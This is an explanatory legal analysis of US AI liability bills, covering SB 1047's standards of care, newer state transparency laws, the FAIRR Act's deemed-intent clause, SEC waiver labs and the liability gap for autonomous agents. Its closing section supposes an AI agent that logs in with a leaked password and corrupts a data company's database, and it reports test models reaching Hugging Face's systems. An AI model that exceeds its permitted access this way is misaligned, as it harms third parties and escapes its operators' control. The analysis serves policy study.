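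As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if people could use it to cause a catastrophe that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model.

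Under early drafts of SB 1047, a developer that could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability could make a "positive safety determination". If it certified the basis for that determination under penalty of perjury, it was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Any other developer had to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut the model down, and follow official guidance and industry best practices. It could then train and release the model unless an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe remained.

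The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". It kept the same test but changed "shall" to "may", so a developer could skip the determination and accept the full duties.

On 5 June the drafters changed the test for the exemption, requiring a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The bill had used "reasonable assurance" since February, but only as a requirement for the safety protocol. The California Legislature's June text added that the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

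Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption, so the full duties applied to every covered model. The protocol now had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes it listed. In August the drafters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

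### The same test results under each version

Suppose L's model just exceeds the final bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. L asks a group of biologists whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The model refuses almost all their requests. After they fine-tune it for a week, it gives useful answers about some of the steps, and the biologists disagree about whether those answers would make an attack much easier. L plans to sell access through its own servers and adds a filter, which misses about one dangerous request in fifty.

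| Version | Test | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability | Whether L overlooked a foreseeable risk when it claimed to have excluded it |
| 16 April | The same, but only if L wants the exemption | The same, if L claims the exemption |
| 5 June | Reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability | How much confidence is enough, short of practical certainty |
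| 20 June | Protocol gives reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk of critical harm | Whether the evidence justified L's confidence in its model and safeguards |
| August, as passed | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm | Whether a reasonable developer would have acted as L did |

L fails the February test. The bill counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, and L can hardly exclude a possibility that its own experts disagree about. L could still release the model, but it had to adopt the safeguards.

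If L had claimed the determination anyway, the text would have given a court some guidance on whether it was reasonable. A determination was unreasonable if it ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, and a risk was foreseeable if any developer of a comparable model had already identified it. The text did not require that developer to have published its finding, so read literally, it made L responsible for knowing what a rival had discovered in a private test. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), a March amendment protected honest mistakes. L would still have complied if it had reported its error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

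The 5 June wording was probably a little easier to meet. If nineteen of twenty biologists had thought the answers useless, L could more plausibly have claimed to have reasonable assurance than to have excluded the possibility. With its experts evenly split, L would probably have failed both tests. The 20 June version helped L more because its test was the risk of harm, which a filter reduces, instead of what the model could do after an expert had modified it.

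A developer may take "reasonable care" without having "reasonable assurance", because the first concerns its conduct and the second concerns the strength of its evidence. For example, it might test a model for months, consult other laboratories and fix every gap it can, but still lack reasonable assurance because nobody yet has a test good enough to show that the model is safe. This difference could decide many cases involving new technology.

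The Legislature's final text listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The February bill had included a similar list for use in jury instructions. The comparison with other developers is the most useful factor to L, because L can read their published protocols. It is also the riskiest for the public, since only a few companies train such models and they could all be doing too little to manage the risks. The text made the factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

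After the August changes, one clause barred a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm, without mentioning care. If an attacker exploited the gap in L's filter, L might show that it had taken reasonable care and still have broken this clause, because the four factors applied only to reasonable care. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the sponsors' guide, defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which doesn't clarify the term. A court could have avoided the conflict by holding that a risk is reasonable once a developer has taken reasonable care to reduce it, but the drafters could have written that rule into the bill.

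If L publishes the weights instead of selling access, users can run the model without the filter. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that committed individuals could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found the release itself careless. Brookings adds that ordinary tort law might lead to the same result without the bill.

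### Who asked for "reasonable care"

The AI company Anthropic (2024) made the clearest request, writing to the Assembly on 23 July 2024 that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. It objected to letting the state enforce a standard of testing before anyone had been harmed, because the best way to test was still a research question. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it applied the policy to a product launch. It proposed that companies write and publish their own safety protocols. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help a court decide whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care".

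Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop plans for a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division, remove the word "perjury", and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It pointed out that the testing rules could be read as forbidding outsiders to test a model before someone had tested it. The bill the legislature passed avoids this problem by exempting "reasonable evaluation" from the duties that apply before use or release.

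The August amendments adopted the reasonable care standard, abolished the agency and removed the perjury provision, but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. Calvin explains the new standard by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm, and he notes that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law. Brookings expects the change to bring less rigour but more legal certainty, because courts have applied the standard for hundreds of years. But none of those cases concerned testing a language model for dangerous biology, so L would know that a court would ask whether its testing showed reasonable care, but not what the court would decide.

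Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it still had doubts about the annual audits, among other things. Auditors had to measure compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, so L's auditor would have had to apply a standard that courts normally apply after an injury. L didn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but ignoring them would have looked bad in a later lawsuit. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying design.

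### Perjury and penalties before harm

Before August, the bill required a senior officer to sign an annual certification under penalty of perjury. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued on 2 August that this would deter developers, because the officer would have to swear to matters such as the "nature and magnitude" of harms that a model might reasonably cause. The officer could face prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster, so lawyers would list every risk they could think of, making the certifications less informative.

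Brookings replies that perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest but mistaken forecast would not be perjury. This addresses the fear of prison better than the prediction about lawyers, because a cautious officer might well list every risk even if a conviction was very unlikely. The August version replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance" sent to the attorney general. According to Calvin, existing law on false documents still applied to that statement.

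Under the February draft of SB 1047, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones, even if no one had been harmed. A court could grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final bill required harm or an imminent risk for most penalties but not for injunctions.

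If L never wrote a protocol and nobody was hurt, it could have owed up to about $10 million under the February bill. Under the final bill it would probably have owed nothing, although a court could have ordered it to write a protocol. Anthropic requested this change, according to Brookings, which considers it a significant loss of protection. Anthropic argued that the prospect of liability after a catastrophe would push companies to find safeguards that work, whereas the state might penalize them for omitting ineffective ones.

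The strength of that incentive would have depended mostly on damages. The penalty for a first violation was at most 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For L that is about $10 million, or 2 per cent of the $500 million in damage that counted as a catastrophe. The final text also let the attorney general recover "monetary damages", but it dropped the February draft's "to persons aggrieved" and didn't specify who would receive the money. According to the sponsors' summary, damages would redress harms caused by violations, which suggests that they were meant for victims.

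The final bill allowed an injunction before critical harm was imminent, although Brookings describes it as letting the attorney general sue only once such harm was imminent or had occurred. Calvin notes that under existing California law, a court will grant an injunction only if a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Anthropic still saw a risk of overreach. A violation could also lead to penalties if it caused any bodily harm or property damage, not just a catastrophe.

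Penalties could also follow a violation that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". If "imminent" applies only to "risk", a distant threat would have been enough, and the limit on early penalties would have been much weaker. The drafters surely meant it to apply to both words, since the purpose of the change was to stop premature enforcement. Writing "an imminent risk or imminent threat" would have removed the ambiguity.

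A less noticed clause in SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to a product. A developer could not have required a customer to indemnify it as a condition of using its model. This is a rare case of drafters trying to stop the stronger party from using a contract to undo a statute's allocation of risk.

### Did developers have to guarantee safety?

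SB 1047 did not require developers to guarantee that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe, though opponents often said it did. Caltech researchers, in a letter cited by Brookings, rightly called that level of confidence "virtually impossible". Even the February draft let a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability go ahead with safeguards. By the time the Caltech letter appeared, the bill expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

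Some earlier wording made the misreading easier. Until 5 June, a protocol could comply by giving reasonable assurance that its safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms". That wording did not specify how much risk was acceptable. The June amendment changed the requirement to preventing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms.

Brookings argues that the misreading probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" from the bill. That is plausible but hard to prove, because better-informed critics also wanted changes. Anthropic argued for reasonable care on the grounds that safety testing was immature. Andreessen Horowitz quoted the sentence about certainty correctly, but complained that it only said what "reasonable assurance" did not mean. A developer that was 60 per cent confident and one that was 98 per cent confident could both have claimed to meet the definition.

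The critics' best argument is that, without agreed safety benchmarks, neither L nor its auditor could have known in advance whether L's tests were good enough. Andreessen Horowitz added that courts might eventually clarify the terms, but that the uncertainty would discourage development in the meantime. It also warned that official guidelines, even voluntary ones, tend to become evidence of what is reasonable. L might therefore have treated the guidance as compulsory.

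The firm was less convincing when it said that the bill created liability well beyond existing tort law. It noted that contracts between software companies and their customers often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. But the catastrophes the bill covered were mostly deaths, injuries and property damage, and California law already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out. The bill added audits, state penalties and limits on contracts to that existing duty.

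The August version met several of Anthropic's objections by removing perjury liability, the new agency and most penalties that could apply before harm occurred. It still left the standard of care imprecise. A list of minimum tests would have given L more certainty, but Anthropic had warned in July that prescribing methods too early could lock the industry into poor ones.

### The veto

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. The message did not mention reasonable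 care, perjury or penalties.

The bill's text supports the first objection. A specialised biology model that cost $5 million to train could never have been covered, because no agency could lower the $100 million threshold. But because of that threshold, small companies knew the bill did not apply to them. A test based on actual danger would have covered the biology model and left many more developers unsure whether the bill applied to them.

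The second objection is partly right. L would have needed a protocol and an audit even if its customers used the model only to summarise emails. But the duty of care concerned catastrophes, and when L trained the model, it could not have known that nobody would use it for anything else.

Newsom also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that any framework must rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. The first point is in tension with the August amendments, which had postponed most penalties until there was harm or an imminent risk of it. The veto message does not mention the standard of care, so the veto is weak evidence that "reasonable care" was too strict or too vague.

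### Published frameworks instead of a duty of care

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had asked for in 2024.

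From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

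These duties give L much more certainty than SB 1047 would have. L can check its revenue, see whether its framework is on its website and record when it sent a report. The remaining vagueness mostly affects paperwork. If L is unsure whether an event is serious enough to report, it can report it anyway, whereas a company unsure whether it has taken reasonable care might have to delay a product for months.

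Anthropic described the weakness of this approach in its August 2024 letter. If transparency is the only requirement, companies can publish very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. Audits could help, but only if the auditor measures L against something more demanding than L's own framework.

People harmed by L's model gain less. They generally still have to sue and prove that L was negligent. L's published framework would help them if L had broken its promises, but much less if L had promised little and kept to it. SB 1047 would have required the court to compare L's protocol with those of its competitors. Under the newer laws, a victim's lawyer can still use the published frameworks to make that comparison, but the judge would have to decide how much weight to give it.

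## Assigning fault and granting waivers: the US financial AI bills

A court applying "reasonable care" looks at what a developer did, but much of US securities law also requires the court to establish what somebody intended. When an AI model causes the harm, perhaps nobody intended anything. Two bills in Congress would change who bears that risk. The 2023 version of the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act treated whoever deployed a model as having the missing intent. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would offer firms waivers instead.

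### Fraud without anyone's intent

Suppose B's AI assistant falsely tells C that a bond fund has a government guarantee, and C loses money when the fund collapses. If one of B's employees had invented the guarantee to win a sale, C could sue for securities fraud. But in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an investor suing under the main anti-fraud rule must prove scienter, a guilty state of mind such as an intention to deceive. Lower courts generally accept recklessness too.

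The law does not treat a model as having a state of mind, so C's lawyers would have to show that a person had the state of mind this claim requires. L's engineers had never heard of the fund, F's testers had asked the assistant other questions, and B's managers trusted F. Each firm may have been careless, but carelessness is not enough. C's best chance would be to show that B had ignored earlier complaints about invented guarantees, which could amount to recklessness.

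In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, need prove only negligence under parts of the Securities Act. But for some kinds of market manipulation, the SEC still has to prove the defendant's purpose. A trading model might learn by trial and error that placing large orders and then cancelling them moves prices in its favour. A trader who did that deliberately would be breaking the law, but perhaps nobody at F or B knew the model was doing it.

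FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, wrote in its 2026 oversight report that its rules and the securities laws "continue to apply" when firms use generative AI, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*. That confirms that B's duties cover the assistant, but it doesn't help C prove intent.

### The 2023 FAIRR Act, phrase by phrase

U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the first *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (FAIRR Act) in December 2023. Section 7 dealt with missing intent in one long sentence.

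It applied to any person who "directly or indirectly, deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model. B plainly deploys the assistant, and F probably causes B to do so by selling it for that purpose. L's position is less clear, because the assistant depends on L's model, which may be enough for "indirectly", but L had no part in the decision to offer it to investors. C might also count if deploying means using, as in Colorado's 2024 act, but the same sentence refers separately to "the use of" a model, which suggests that the two words mean different things. The sponsors' press release, Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond* (2023), blurs the distinction by describing the bill as making "anyone who uses an AI model" responsible for what it does.

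Under the sentence, each of these people was then "deemed to satisfy" any requirement of scienter, another state of mind or negligence in the federal securities laws, whatever they actually thought. C would no longer have to prove that anyone at B meant to deceive, but would still have to prove that the assistant made a false statement that mattered. If the assistant had only recommended an honest fund that later lost value, the deemed intent would probably not help C, because there might be no violation.

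The sentence was not limited to civil cases. Wilful violations of the securities laws are crimes, so as worded, it could have let a manager who merely failed to take reasonable steps meet the mental requirement for a criminal offence. A court would probably have resisted that reading, and the drafters could have ruled it out by adding the word "civil".

The deemed state of mind extended to everything the model did and "any outcome resulting from the use of such model", whether or not B could have foreseen it. For example, a fraudster might use the assistant to write false news about a company and then sell its shares. But the part of the sentence that imposed liability mentioned only "acts, practices or conduct", so B could have argued that an outcome alone did not make it liable. The defence did mention outcomes, so B might have had to take precautions against outcomes for which it could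 not be liable.

That defence protected anyone who "took reasonable steps" to prevent the acts and the outcome. Such steps "may include" written policies designed to prevent violations, but it is unclear whether good policies would be enough. It is also unclear how specific the steps had to be. For example, B might have a policy for checking recommendations but none for invented guarantees. The words "such acts" suggest that B had to guard against this particular mistake, but the example of written policies refers to violations in general. The word "unless" before the defence suggests that B would have to prove it, although the bill didn't expressly assign the burden of proof.

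The clause would have treated people and models differently. Suppose B's staff make 20 false statements in every 1,000 conversations, all by honest mistake, and the assistant makes five. No client could win a fraud suit over the staff's 20 statements, but B could be liable for the assistant's five unless it proved it had taken reasonable steps. A firm worried about lawsuits might keep the less accurate staff. Supporters of the clause could answer that a firm can test a model thousands of times before launch, and that without the clause perhaps nobody would be liable for the five.

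Finally, the bill defined artificial intelligence but not "model". The definition comes from a 2020 statute and covers machine-based systems that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", as the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes. That could include an old trading program that sells whenever a price falls by 5 per cent. Because "model" is undefined, it is also unclear whether the model in C's case is L's original, F's fine-tuned version or the whole assistant with its filters, which affects who counts as the developer and who as the deployer.

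### Waivers and treble penalties

Section 7 also limited what developers could do by contract. If a model defect led to a securities law violation, nobody could waive the developer's civil liability for design defects or breach of implied warranties, which are promises of basic quality that the law adds to a sale.

F's standard contract with B may exclude this liability. Under the bill, the exclusion would have stood if the assistant lost clients' money lawfully, but not if the defect led to a violation. To sue F, B might therefore have had to prove that B itself had broken the law. The wording could also have prevented B from settling, since a settlement usually waives the claim. It probably would not have stopped F from demanding an indemnity, since an indemnity waives no claim.

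L's licence presumably offers the model "as is", without warranties, as open licences usually do. The bill might have made that disclaimer ineffective, but it created no new warranties, and someone who gives a model away probably owes none.

Section 6 would have tripled the maximum civil penalty for violations involving "machine-manipulated media", which broadly means faked video, images and sound, though a judge could still have imposed less. Warner's office described this as treble penalties when AI is used in violations of SEC rules, which is much broader than the text. The section would have covered a fake video of a chief executive announcing a bankruptcy, but probably not the assistant's false sentence about a guarantee.

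| Party | Deploys the model or causes others to? | Possible "reasonable steps" | Effect of the ban on waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Arguable, through "indirectly" | Unclear, since L cannot see how others use its weights | Its licence terms might not protect it |
| F | Probably, by selling the assistant to B | Testing for false claims and warning B of known errors | It could not exclude liability to B for some defects |
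| B | Yes | Written policies, checks on answers and a way to switch the assistant off | It would keep some claims against F |
| C | Probably not | None needed | It would keep any claim it already had against F or L |

### The 2026 FAIRR Act and rules from the SEC

AGORA's database entry *FAIRR Act* (2023) lists the 2023 bill as defunct. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, S. 5358, on 6 August 2026. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *FAIRR Act*, the new bill leaves most of the work on liability to the SEC, which would have 180 days to write rules requiring firms to test and monitor their AI, keep people in charge of it, limit its permissions, and set out when staff must escalate a problem.

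The 2026 bill probably drops the deeming clause, though the evidence is thin. PolicyRisk's summary doesn't mention scienter. It describes a provision making clear that using AI does not let firms break or avoid securities laws, which sounds more like a restatement of existing law. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) lists the parts of the US Code that the bill concerns. These include the definitions section of the Securities Exchange Act, but not the penalties section that the 2023 bill amended or the general citation under which that bill's liability clause appeared. This suggests that the drafters also dropped the treble penalties, but a list of citations can't show exactly what a bill would do.

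If the deeming clause has gone, C loses the most and the developers gain. The 2023 clause would have made it easier to prove fraud in court, whereas an SEC rule on testing would generally create only a regulatory duty. The rules would apply to brokers such as B, dealers, exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies, and issuers of securities. F and L would not be covered as makers of models, although either might be covered as an issuer if it had sold shares. The summary doesn't mention investment advisers, who give advice or manage money for a fee. If the bill leaves them out too, a firm offering the same assistant might avoid the rules by registering as an adviser instead of a broker.

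Detailed rules could give B much more certainty than "reasonable steps". For example, the SEC could require a person to approve any order above a fixed amount. But B would have to wait for the rules, and a later commission could change them.

An earlier SEC proposal shows how this can go wrong. In 2023 the agency proposed requiring brokers and advisers to find the conflicts of interest created by their use of "predictive data analytics" and similar technologies, and to eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. The proposal covered almost any algorithm, model or similar process that predicts or guides investment behaviour, including F's assistant and perhaps a spreadsheet that ranks funds by past returns. Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsors the Senate version of the waiver bill, said it would have imposed "sweeping, unclear restrictions", raised costs and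 shut out smaller firms, according to MeriTalk. The SEC withdrew it in 2025 under new leadership. By then brokers had spent about two years not knowing whether they would have to review every tool they used, and customers had gained no protection.

Agencies can also leave a question open. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent 2026 excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general pressed Congress to do the opposite. In a June letter to the Treasury, Senator Mark Warner complained that banks relying on outside vendors for AI face scrutiny from examiners "without clearly defined supervisory expectations" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand*, 2026). He also asked how the law should protect customers and banks from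 an agent's mistakes.

A House bill, the *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give this kind of power to every federal agency that enforces a law. An agency could regulate uses of algorithms that are likely to "materially contribute" to violations, and breaking the agency's rule would count as breaking the underlying law. The SEC could perhaps require B to test for false statements and treat a missed test as a violation of an anti-fraud statute, without having to prove intent. This would have nearly the same effect as the deeming clause, with a clearer duty. But it would apply only when the agency enforced the law, so it would not help C's lawsuit.

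### Applying for a waiver

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a product under relaxed rules. An early draft of the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* used that term, but later versions call it an "AI Innovation Lab". Under the U.S. House of Representatives' 2025 bill of the same name, seven federal agencies would each run a lab, and only firms that one of these agencies regulates could apply. B could apply, but L and F generally could not, because they only make software.

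Suppose B wants to try the assistant on 5,000 clients. An SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to take care that each recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. B asks to replace this with a monthly check on a sample of recommendations. Its application must:

- identify the regulation and propose another way to comply with it
- explain how B would manage the risks
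- explain the benefits to the public or to customers, and to efficiency, innovation, security or compliance
- explain why the project would not threaten the financial system or national security, and how it fits the purposes of the money-laundering rules
- propose an end date and limits on the project's size and growth
- include a business plan and an estimate of the economic impact.

Some of these requirements are weaker than they look. A firm can meet the public-benefit requirement by improving customers' access to a financial product, which almost any new product does. The requirement that B explain why its alternative way of complying is "essential to the operation of the entity" could be very strict. B has operated for years without the assistant, so it could hardly meet that test if the SEC read the words literally.

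The SEC would have to approve the application if B showed it was "more likely than not" that it met the conditions. An official who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the project threatened the financial system would have to treat the condition that it pose no such threat as met. Woodall (2026) points out in *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a critique for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, that this standard is especially risky for AI because a model can change after approval and become less likely to meet the conditions.

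Woodall also argues that the 2026 versions would stop regulators from enforcing statutes, including those on civil rights. Under the 2025 text, a firm could ask to waive or modify only "a regulation", so the federal ban on lending discrimination, which is in a statute, would still apply. But agencies enforce such statutes largely through detailed regulations, and waiving those could make discrimination harder to detect.

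### When the agency does not answer

The agency would have 120 days to decide and could extend this by another 120. If it still had not decided by the end of the extension, the application would be "deemed approved". B would therefore ordinarily wait at most 240 days, which would help it plan a launch. But automatic approval applies only after an extension. The bill doesn't specify what would happen if the SEC let the first 120 days pass without extending them, and B might then have to sue to get a decision.

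Automatic approval would also leave the terms unclear. Normally the SEC would send B a notice with the waiver's end date and any extra conditions. If the SEC never replied, presumably B's own proposals would apply, and C would be protected only by the limits B had suggested. The bill also tells agencies to require that each project last at least a year, but the same provision sets no maximum.

Once B had a waiver, the SEC could enforce the rule only in the way B's approved plan allowed. It could still act against fraud or an "unsafe or unsound practice". If "fraud" here requires scienter, the invented guarantee may not count, because nobody intended it. "Unsafe or unsound practice" is a term from banking law, and its meaning for a broker is unclear. The clause limits only agencies, so C could still sue, but would again have to prove intent.

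If Congress had also passed the 2023 deeming clause, B could have cited its approved plan as evidence of "reasonable steps", even if the plan was approved only because the SEC had not replied.

The rules on refusals are drafted even less carefully. If the SEC refused an application, it could not take enforcement action over the project until 30 days after giving its reasons. The exception for fraud is in the clause on approvals, so it might not apply to refusals. A firm already selling a dubious product could therefore apply, expecting a refusal, and delay enforcement by at least a month. An agency could ask a court to stop a project that presented an "immediate danger" to consumers or investors, but for financial markets it would need to show only "a risk". This power appears under the heading on denials but seems meant to cover approved projects too, which the drafters could have made clear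 by giving it its own heading.

### Can firms choose their regulator?

The 2025 bill assigns regulators by type of firm. Banks and credit unions apply to their usual regulators, brokers and advisers to the SEC, and most other firms to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). According to Woodall, the version a House committee approved in 2026 gives the CFPB the same role in banks' projects as other regulators.

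A financial group has some choice of regulator because it can decide which of its companies runs the project, though B itself could not just apply to the most lenient agency. The bill takes its list of banking regulators from a statute that also covers subsidiaries of bank holding companies. If a banking group owned B, B's regulator under the bill would seem to be the Federal Reserve rather than the SEC. The group could also run the assistant through a national bank or a state-chartered one, which have different regulators.

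B would need a second agency's approval only to change that agency's rule. It would have to tell its other regulators about the application within five business days, but they would have no vote. Joint approvals follow the same process as single applications, including automatic approval, so if the Federal Reserve agreed and the SEC never answered, B could argue that the SEC had agreed too.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, a cryptocurrency bill, includes the AI labs and adds a separate sandbox run jointly by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets. The joint sandbox is for "innovative" activities, which the bill defines to include AI, according to Croke Fairchild's *The Agent Economy in CLARITY* (2026). A broker eligible for both the labs and the joint sandbox could compare their conditions before deciding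 where to apply.

### The case for and against the labs

The House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* lists the bill's sponsors, who come from both parties. Rounds argues that a "safe space for experimentation" would help firms innovate and regulators learn, without applying rules that do not fit the technology. America's Credit Unions' *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee* records the industry's support. The strongest argument for the bill is that B would know before launching the assistant whether a monthly check was enough. Without a waiver, B might have to launch it and find out from an enforcement action.

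In December 2025, 64 civil rights, consumer, labour and technology groups opposed the bill. In a letter quoted in Americans for Financial Reform's *More than 60 Civil Rights, Consumer, Labor, Technology Organizations Oppose Legislation* (2025), they accepted that AI could reduce costs and detect fraud, but argued that firms would capture most of the benefits while customers and the economy bore the risks. They were particularly worried about discrimination in lending. By August 2026 the coalition had grown to 78 groups, which told the Senate that the exemptions were vague, according to JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026).

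Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026) overstates its case in claiming that firms could deploy AI "without regulatory supervision, oversight, or enforcement". The bill's 2025 text keeps enforcement against fraud, lets agencies add conditions, and requires them to set consequences for firms that break their plans. Woodall dismisses the power to add conditions as meaningless, but its wording is broad enough that a determined regulator could demand a great deal, though the bill would not require a reluctant one to add any conditions.

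The objection about customers is harder to answer. According to Woodall, firms would not have to tell customers that they were using AI or let them opt out. The agencies' annual reports could not name participating firms, so C might never learn that B had been operating under relaxed rules. An application also does not have to include a plan for compensating customers if the test goes wrong.

Consumer advocates also doubt that the labs would help good firms. Frayer, Peterson-Cassin and Winters, of the Consumer Federation of America, argue that a sandbox could shelter companies that can survive only inside it. Woodall adds that financial firms already use AI for credit scoring, trading and customer service under existing law, which weakens the claim that they need waivers to start using it.

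A narrower bill could still give firms the written answer they want while meeting many of these objections. It could treat an agency's silence as a refusal, list the regulations that no agency may waive, set a maximum length for each project, and make firms compensate customers for losses that the waived rule would have prevented.

The current bills are unlikely to get that far. The House committee reported an amended version of the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 24 June 2026. In September a Senate motion to take up the cryptocurrency bill failed by 49 votes to 50, and the bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats then take control, and Representative Bill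 Foster has already drafted a bill on oversight of AI in finance (PYMNTS, *Financial Oversight Draft Bill Gets Early Start on Democrats’ AI Agenda*, 2026).

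## Writing liability for what an AI agent does on its own

C, who lost money on a recommendation, was at least B's customer. Suppose F turns the assistant into an AI agent, and B uses it to gather market data overnight. F ships the agent with two limits. It may read only public web pages, and someone on B's staff must approve each new site it visits. The staff find the approvals tedious, so B turns off the approval requirement on F's settings page. The limit to public pages stays in place.

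The agent reaches a site run by S, a small data company, where the pages it needs are behind a login. It finds a password that somebody left in a public file, logs in, and corrupts S's database while copying records. Repairs cost S $40,000. Nobody told the agent to log in, and S has no contract with L, F or B.

### Why S may have no claim

S could recover nothing under most of the clauses described so far. They cover only discrimination or catastrophes, create duties owed only to the state, or, like the deemed-intent clause in the 2023 FAIRR Act, apply only to securities violations.

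If one of B's employees had used the password, S could have sued B, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. Software is not an employee, so this rule does not apply. S could claim that B was negligent, but would have to show that B should have foreseen something like this, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss.

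The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue, but its central offences require that someone intentionally accessed the computer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws when an AI agent acts on its own, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) likewise finds that existing law may have no clear-cut answer.

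This matters more because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", but S could not sue anyone for breaking them.

Congress began to address the problem seriously after July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) links several new bills to the incident.

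### The AI LEAD Act: an agent as a defective product

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over harmful ones. In a press release, Hawley compared AI to a toy car, noting that parents can sue the manufacturer if a defect hurts their child (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

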